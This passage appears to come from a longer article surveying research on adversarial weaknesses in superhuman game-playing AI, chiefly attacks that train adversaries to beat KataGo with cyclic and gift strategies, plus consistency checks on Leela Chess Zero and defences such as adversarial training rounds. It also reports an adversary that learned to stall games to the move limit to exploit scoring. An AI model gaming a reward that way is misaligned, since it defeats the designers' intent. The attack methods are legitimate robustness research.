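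Even the five-heap program did not play at an expert level. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The policy output gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Of more than four million visits in the search, only about nine went to the winning move. The search made over a thousand times as many visits as the game has positions, so a simple program that checked each position once would have solved the game almost immediately.

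The rule is hard to learn because partial information helps so little. If every heap contains either one counter or none, the player to move wins when the number of counters is odd, so seeing all but one of the heaps gives no information about who is winning. But in chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of the result, and a network can improve gradually by learning rough patterns.

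Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on five heaps. In one, they replaced the network with tables that had a separate entry for each position. The tables found the right move about twice as often as the network but were no better at picking the winner. In the other, each player could take counters only from their own heaps, so the exclusive-or rule no longer applied and the best plan was to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds, but that game is much easier, so the result mainly confirms that the training program worked.

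The network was small, and it read the heaps in order, although their order doesn't matter in Nim. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero's method can never master the game. But their results show that a system's rating can rise even though it hasn't learned a rule that can be stated in two sentences. KataGo's trouble with cyclic groups may have a similar cause.

Zhou and Riis also examined Leela Chess Zero. In a position from a game against Stockfish, Leela had a forced checkmate in five moves, but its search did not find it in more than a million visits. The policy output preferred a different rook move. Zhou and Riis expect a conventional alpha-beta search to find such a mate almost at once. In a position they built to work like a small game of Nim, the policy output preferred a losing pawn move, but the search corrected this after only three visits.

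### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with perfect solvers in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to get four in a row. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses.

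Kong and colleagues trained one version of the program in the usual way and a second with auxiliary supervision, meaning an extra training target. A solver supplied the best moves for positions from the self-play games, and training pushed the second version's policy output towards those moves. The search did not use the solver. Each version then played 60 games against itself in each setting.

| Game | Standard: best moves | Standard: games without a mistake | With solver's moves: best moves | With solver's moves: games without a mistake |
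|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 61% | 0 | 95% | 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47% | 0 | 100% | 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

On both rectangular Chomp boards, the standard program made its first mistake on the opening move of every game. In Connect Four, it made its first mistake within the first two moves on average. The extra supervision delayed that mistake to about the sixth move.

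In the published examples on square Chomp boards, the standard program played perfectly by first removing everything except the top row and the left column, then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No such copying strategy exists on non-square boards, where the winning moves follow no obvious pattern. A perfect score on square boards would have been a misleading measure of how well the program had learned Chomp in general.

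The version with auxiliary supervision never made a mistake in its full games on the 10-by-11 board. However, it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves, so in Zhou and Riis's terms it was a champion but not an expert.

Kong and colleagues suspect that self-play gives too weak a training signal for perfect play. One reason is that the value output is trained on the results of games between imperfect players. In Connect Four, the player the solver judged to be losing went on to win in 117 of 814 cases, so the program learned to treat those positions as wins. But this still happened with auxiliary supervision, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

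The Chomp network was tested with the three most recent positions as input instead of one, because earlier work by Riis had suggested that this helps in Nim. In Chomp it made play worse on one board and no better on the other.

These small programs had only 10 rounds of training in Chomp and 20 in Connect Four. Longer training might have corrected some of the mistakes, so the percentages are weak evidence about a system with KataGo's resources. The remedy also would not work in Go, because no solver can supply the right moves on a full-sized board.

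### Checking whether evaluations agree

Full-sized chess has no solver. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead compared pairs of positions that must have the same value, apart from the change of sign when the other player is to move. They used four checks on Leela Chess Zero:

- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who is winning.
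- **Recommended move:** the value should stay nearly the same after the move that Leela considers best.
- **Swapped colours:** exchanging the two sides' positions and the turn to move should make no difference.
- **Rotation and reflection:** without pawns or castling, the direction of the board doesn't matter.

The first three checks used 400,000 positions from master games. The last check needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so it used 200,000 randomly generated positions with eight pieces each. Leela used 400 visits, and its values range from −1 to +1. The table shows how often two values that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

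| Check | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.07% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A difference of more than 0.5 is as large as the gap between a draw and an expected result 50% better than a draw, so these errors are serious even though they are rare. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it put the chance at 0%, because White could then force checkmate.

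More search reduced the failures, but slowly. For recommended moves, the share of differences above 0.25 fell from 11.2% with one visit to 0.5% with 100, 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200. Across the thresholds that Fluri and colleagues compared, eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only about three to seven.

The researchers also searched for failures deliberately. Their program started with random positions without pawns, kept those on which Leela's evaluations were least consistent, and changed them slightly over many rounds. At 1,600 visits, this found up to nine times as many of the large failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a deliberate search could find.

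Stockfish also had inconsistencies, but its figures are not directly comparable with Leela's because it rates a position as a certain win more readily. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish with its neural scoring and with its older hand-written rules, giving each version enough search to match Leela's strength. The hand-written version was more consistent, but it examined about 4.1 million positions per move, compared with 81,000 for the neural version. When both versions had the same amount of search, the hand-written one was no longer more consistent.

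These checks can prove that an error exists, but they don't show which of the two evaluations is wrong. They also miss any error that a program makes in both positions. For example, if KataGo misjudges a cyclic group in the same way on the original board and its reflection, it will pass the test and still lose the group.

### Extra stones in Go

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for errors in Go by adding one or two stones to territory that already belonged to one side, where they should not matter. They used a stronger setting of KataGo, with 800 visits, to check that each stone left the chance of winning nearly unchanged. The best move was therefore the same as before, and they tested whether KataGo with less search still found it.

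In one example, Black could capture a group of white stones and win. After the researchers added two stones far from that group, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead of capturing the group.

They ran this test on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and counted an attack as successful if they found at least one such error in the game.

| Visits | Games with a bad move | Games with a wrong evaluation |
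|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 68% | 58% |

At 50 visits, the attack tried an average of about 90,000 positions per game to look for one bad move, so these percentages do not mean that adding two stones usually makes KataGo play a bad move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best humans somewhere below 128 visits, so 50 may or may not be enough to do so. The results don't cover the thousands of visits that KataGo normally uses in a match.

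Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and agreed on the other 10 after more thought. They could confirm that every bad move the network made without search was wrong, but only 70% of those it made with search, because the remaining mistakes were harder to understand.

Wang and colleagues object that the added stones create an unrealistic history of moves. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the board, and here those moves are two pointless stones that strong players would not have played at that moment. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's policy output over the real order of moves and an altered one, the attack's success rate against the network alone fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. The history therefore explains some of the errors,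 but many remain.

### Fortresses and a team of players

Fortresses, which had troubled search-based chess engines, also give researchers positions with a known answer. The mathematician Roger Penrose published a well-known one in 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has a king and four pawns. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind blocked pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. An average player can work out that White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, but chess engines tend to rate the position as hugely favorable to Black.

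In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tested AlphaZero on positions of this kind and other difficult puzzles. They then trained a team of AlphaZero players that shared one network and received an added reward for playing differently from one another. A rule selected which player to use in each position. The team solved twice as many of the difficult puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero and was about 50 rating points stronger in games from various openings.

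One player on the team may correctly judge a position that another misjudges. But the players were all trained with the same method, and they could all still misjudge a kind of position that is rare in all their games. AlphaZero solved many more of the puzzles when its training games started from the puzzle positions, which suggests that it had lacked relevant training more than ability.

### When an opponent can force an error

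An opponent can exploit an error in a legal position only if they can steer the program into that position often enough, without giving up too much, and then punish the mistake. None of the tests above requires an error to meet these conditions, and the errors they find differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit.

Lan and colleagues' positions are especially hard to reach. It is KataGo's turn both before and after the stones are added, so to reach the changed position in a game, KataGo would have had to spend a turn on a meaningless stone or a pass. But the attack only uses positions in which KataGo finds a good move before the change, so in a real game it would play that move. An opponent could try to place a harmless stone earlier, but that would change the move history, and the error might disappear. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to guide a program into these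 positions.

Fluri and colleagues' random positions with eight pieces and no pawns are no easier to reach on purpose. The errors in master games are closer to ordinary play. If a game contained 40 positions like the master-game positions they tested, each with a 0.03% chance of a large disagreement after the recommended move, about one game in 80 would include such a disagreement. A disagreement does not always mean a losing move, and an opponent who waited for one would usually lose first.

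The five-heap Nim program is much easier to exploit. An opponent who moves first can take two counters from the heap of seven, leaving the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The program could now win by taking seven counters from the heap of nine, but it takes eight, and the opponent can then win by removing the heap of three. To set this trap, the opponent gives up a first move that would have won against anyone, which was to take the whole heap of nine. In Kong and colleagues' rectangular Chomp games, the standard program made a losing opening move on its own, so an opponent only needed to know how to continue.

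The cyclic attack on KataGo also meets the full requirement. Errors found by the other tests may be a good starting point for finding such a strategy, but games against the unchanged program would be needed to show that an opponent can reach each error.

Some attacks give the opponent powers that no player has. In Kujur's *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removes some of a program's legal options before it chooses. Kujur tested this on programs trained by self-play in simplified poker games and on small grids, none of them AlphaZero-style systems. In the largest poker game, an attacker that learned which options to remove cost the program 3.00 units per hand, compared with 0.63 for random removal. Kujur assumes that the attacker controls the environment, as the operator of a platform might. A chess player can limit the opponent's replies by giving check but cannot forbid a move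 that the rules allow, so these losses are not evidence of what a human opponent could achieve.

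## Attempts to make Go systems robust

If a network misjudges rings because it has seen too few of them, an obvious remedy is to train it on more. Wu has done this with KataGo since December 2022. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the improved networks and tried a more thorough version of this training. They judged each defence by whether someone could still train an adversary to beat it, because stopping a known attack is little evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

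### Three measures of robustness

A program fails the human-robustness standard described earlier if a person of ordinary skill could take over from it at chosen moments and deliberately get a much better result. The improvement must be deliberate, so lucky habits don't count. For example, beginners sometimes hurry to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves, but it may also remove stones that an attacker was going to use. Players lose this accidental protection once they learn that such captures are unnecessary.

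Tseng and colleagues apply the standard only to opponents that someone could train at reasonable cost with access to the program's outputs. Without such a limit, no program could meet the standard, because we can always imagine a far stronger opponent that resigns as soon as a human takes over.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of a successful attack. For a program that spends a fixed amount of computation on each move,

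robustness at level p = the least computation that trains an adversary to win at least a share 1 − p of its games

The adversary may use no more computation per move than the program does, and it has to win a fraction 1 − p of its games, which is 90% at p = 0.1. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the computation needed to train such an adversary, because nobody can try every training method. At p = 0.5, that computation can't exceed what it took to train the program, even if no attack has been found, because a copy of the program wins half its games against the original.

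For this reason Tseng and colleagues also express an attack's training compute as a percentage of the victim's. Their estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher than Wang and colleagues' estimate, which puts the original cyclic attack at 10% instead of 14%.

Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each program play a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. If a program needs more search to beat a weak adversary than to beat its own copy, search corrects the program's mistakes poorly. All the defended programs needed more search against the strongest adversaries than against their own copies, although search helped a great deal against some other adversaries.

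### Starting self-play from ring positions

KataGo's self-play games normally start from the beginning. Under the new training, about one game in 1,250 (0.08%) instead started from a position with a ring, written by hand and modelled on the adversary's strategy. KataGo plays both sides from there, so the network learns what happens to the ring. A contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a discussion on a Go forum, said the new positions covered rings but not the pass attack. Online players later discovered more rings, and adding these raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

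The old adversary's win rate collapsed after several hundred million more training steps. Wang and colleagues then trained new adversaries, starting from networks they already had, and Tseng and colleagues later did the same.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
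| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The training made KataGo harder to attack. *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary, describes the December 2023 network's defences as real but incomplete. The continuous adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this was because KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that still worked.

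In February 2024 Wu added positions from the continuous and gift attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 processor-days to produce the big cyclic adversary. This extra training took less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped to save computation.

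The big adversary also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more often than the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network. The network was therefore weaker than the first test suggested. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous adversary had settled by chance on a narrow kind of ring that was then hard to improve.

### The gift attack

In the gift attack, KataGo adds a stone that lets the adversary capture two, and the superko rule then stops KataGo from recapturing one. In one game on *Adversarial policies in Go*, play looks normal for more than 100 moves and KataGo takes an early lead before it gives up the two stones. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without superko.

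KataGo's network receives the superko rule in force and a marker on every move that the rule forbids. But when Wu changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network has generalised too far. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, where the extra stone does no harm, and the exact form of the superko rule matters in fewer than one position in a thousand. He also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the flaw probably predates the training on rings.

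One commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that the gift attack works like the horizon effect, with the loss too many moves away for the network to foresee. Wu disagreed because the whole sequence takes only two or three moves. Because the sequence is so short, a larger search also corrects the mistake more easily than it does with rings.

To find an attack that wasn't cyclic, Tseng and colleagues had started this adversary from an early network of the original training run, before that run settled on cyclic attacks. Partway through training, the adversary learned to drag out games with long ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, where the training program scored the unfinished board. At one point 59% of games ended this way. The researchers first counted these games as losses, then made the penalty larger than for the worst possible defeat, which finally stopped the stalling.

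### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people collecting positions. Tseng and colleagues instead let KataGo play directly against an adversary and repeated the process for nine rounds, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary.

In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves in the adversary games but from both sides' moves in self-play, so about 90% of the training data came from self-play. The researchers then froze KataGo's network and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most of its games at a chosen amount of search or reached its computing limit.

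KataGo learned each defence quickly. In the first round, its results levelled off after 14 processor-days. At 256 visits, every new network soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, but rarely all of them, even though the adversary was a poor Go player. The networks also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, because the games from those rounds stayed in the training data. This kept the training from going in circles the way simple self-play does in rock-paper-scissors.

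The adversary made very little progress in rounds 5, 6 and 8, but the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat the networks from those rounds too.

The ninth adversary also beat the final network, winning 59% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Counting all nine rounds and the original adversary, its training used 26% as much computation as the final network's. The final network's total includes KataGo's original training and the earlier rounds on both sides. The ninth adversary favoured a ring around a very small group of its own stones. Earlier adversaries had used other sizes and places, but to a human the differences are minor and the defence is equally easy.

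A real attacker might not have trained against every round of the defence, so Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against only the final version of KataGo, starting from the same early network as the gift adversary. It won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a superhuman setting, and its training took less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo. It also used a ring, this time a long one, and left many of its own stones one move from capture. In one example, KataGo could have captured any of several groups but filled its own last liberty instead.

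This adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. Another, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits but failed in the same way when KataGo searched more. The original adversary had quickly gone on to beat the undefended KataGo at larger searches. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection at high visit counts, though not against the adversary that had trained through all of them.

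They also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 network that the researchers started from won 66% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits each. In principle, a Go system can become robust without losing strength, since perfect play is also perfectly robust. Wu has kept the share of ring positions much lower, partly because most people use KataGo for normal games.

### Why new attacks keep appearing

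In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. An adversary that has stopped training keeps building similar shapes, so KataGo can learn the right reply from a limited set of examples. But the next adversary can win by finding just one shape that those examples didn't cover.

There are many possible shapes. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists factors that can decide a race between groups to capture each other: the number of liberties each group has, how many they share, the size of their eyes, possible ko fights, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give 59,049 combinations, and a ring can change the right answer in any of them. Ordinary races vary just as much, but self-play produces them constantly, so the network trains on far more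 of them than races with rings.

Wu also describes a rule about eyes that fails for rings. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning that the opponent can force the owner to fill it by threatening to capture some of the stones around it. A ring can live with two false eyes, a shape that players call a two-headed dragon. The stones beside each eye stay connected to the rest of the group the other way around the ring, so the opponent can't capture them separately. Wu thinks the network relies on rules of this kind, which work for ordinary groups.

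Once an adversary has found one weakness that wins, training also does little to push it toward a second. Wu therefore thinks that chance mostly determines which kind of ring a particular adversary uses. If so, the handful of variants found so far is little guide to how many are left.

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding a way to train adversaries with less computation, so that KataGo could practise against many more of them. In the later attack on the final network, going from a working attack at 256 visits to one at 1,024 took slightly more than four times the computation, largely because KataGo's extra search added computation to the training games. They also suggest continuing to update KataGo while an attacker is still learning against it, which would work only where the attacker can't download a copy.

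### Other ways to train against exploits

Tseng and colleagues also mention, but did not test, training methods that include a wider range of opponents or aim directly at a Nash equilibrium.

DeepMind used league training for AlphaStar. A league contains main players, which are meant to become strong, and exploiters, which are trained only to beat other players. Some exploiters train against the current main players and some against the whole league. At intervals the system saves a fixed copy of each player. The main players train against themselves and these copies, with more games against the copies that still beat them. An exploiter that beats the main players with an odd trick is useful even if it loses to every other player, because the main players then have to learn to stop the trick. The nine rounds described above were a small league of this kind, with one exploiter at a time.

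Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more formal method. The program keeps a list of strategies and a table of how each does against the others. It calculates an equilibrium mixture of the listed strategies, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, adds it to the list and repeats. Starting from rock alone, the method solves rock-paper-scissors in three steps.

| Strategies on the list | Equilibrium mixture | Best response |
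|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing does better |

With exact best responses, the method must end at an equilibrium in any finite game, but it may have to list a huge number of strategies first. In Go, each best response would be approximate and would take a lot of compute to train. If each used as much compute as the original cyclic adversary, training ten would take as much as KataGo's entire training up to 2022.

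DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, uses a third approach. Stratego players hide the identity of their pieces, and by Tseng and colleagues' figure the game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. During training, each player pays a penalty for departing from a reference strategy and receives whatever penalty the opponent pays:

adjusted payoff = payoff − η · log(π / π_ref) + the opponent's penalty

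Here π is the probability the player gives to the chosen move, π_ref is its probability under the reference strategy, and η sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, learning that would otherwise circle the equilibrium settles at one point. The penalty pulls that point towards the reference, so it is not yet an equilibrium of the real game. The program therefore makes that point the new reference and starts again.

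The example below applies this to the rock-paper-scissors player from earlier who favours rock, with η = 0.5.

| Stage | Rock / paper / scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| First reference | 50 / 30 / 20% | 0.30 |
| After one round | 36 / 41 / 23% | 0.13 |
| After two | 29 / 41 / 30% | 0.12 |
| After three | 28 / 37 / 35% | 0.08 |

Further rounds bring the strategy closer to one third each. A smaller η needs fewer rounds but makes the learning within each round less stable.

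League training and PSRO seem better suited to finding cyclic attacks, because both train opponents that are rewarded only for beating the current system. Wang and colleagues' adversary found rings under the same incentive. DeepNash has no such opponent, and its training games might contain as few large rings as KataGo's do. When a network replaces exact calculation, none of the three methods guarantees that a Go program will learn the right answer in positions it rarely reaches.

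A fair test would involve training new exploiters against the finished program, because a program can have a high rating and still have this kind of weakness. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats exploitability separately from Elo ratings for programs that play fighting video games. But both players act at once in those games, so they are a poor substitute for Go. Nobody appears to have trained a Go program of KataGo's strength by one of these methods and then attacked it.

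### KataGo in 2026

In the interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved" and expects the network to keep misjudging some combinations with a large enough ring.

The published win rates are for older networks. The most recent one that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and it wasn't KataGo's strongest even then. Wu had begun releasing larger networks that month, but the researchers' modified version of KataGo couldn't run them without extra programming.

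KataGo has changed considerably since. The release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list bug fixes and better support for Apple computers. By the end of August, KataGo had reached version 1.18.1, and its developers had added networks built on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, an online service that analyses Go games, reports much stronger analysis with the same amount of search and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. AI Sensei sells this analysis, and its announcement gives no figures and doesn't mention rings.

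Earlier experiments don't clearly show what to expect from KataGo's new transformer networks. A cyclic attack beat Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer, but the attack worked much less often against Ju and colleagues' mixed network than against a purely convolutional one. KataGo's transformers are also stronger than either the vision transformer or the mixed network, and they draw on a longer history of training on rings.

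Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against cyclic attacks. Checking them on known ring positions would be easy but inconclusive, because the May 2024 network almost never lost to the known attacks, but a new adversary still beat it. To find out whether the new networks resist cyclic attacks, someone would have to train an adversary against them, with KataGo searching as much as it does in normal use.

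### From Go to other systems

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be an easy place to build a robust system. The programs are far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Training already involves an opponent that is trying to win. There was also a known weakness that a person can explain to a novice. They argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be even harder in open-ended real-world tasks.

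The argument depends on Go being an easy case, but in some respects Go is a hard one. A program that is winning everywhere else on the board can lose the game by misjudging one large group, and the correct judgement may depend on a single liberty. In many other tasks, a small misjudgement does only a little harm, or somebody has time to correct it. The attackers also had a private copy of KataGo that did not change, whereas a company that runs a system on its own computers can watch for suspicious patterns and repair the system after the first successful attack.

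The defences were also small in scale. Wu devoted a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games to rings, and only a small part of the computation in the nine rounds went to defence. Their failure doesn't show that a much larger effort would fail.

Tseng and colleagues can answer that Go is hardly an exception, since image classifiers and language models also fail on inputs designed to fool them. But that evidence would be just as strong without the Go experiments. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a system can far surpass humans on average, train against a known attack, and still lose to a variant that an amateur could stop. This conclusion doesn't depend on Go being easy, and it is enough to justify the researchers' recommendation to test robustness separately in other fields as systems there begin to outperform people.
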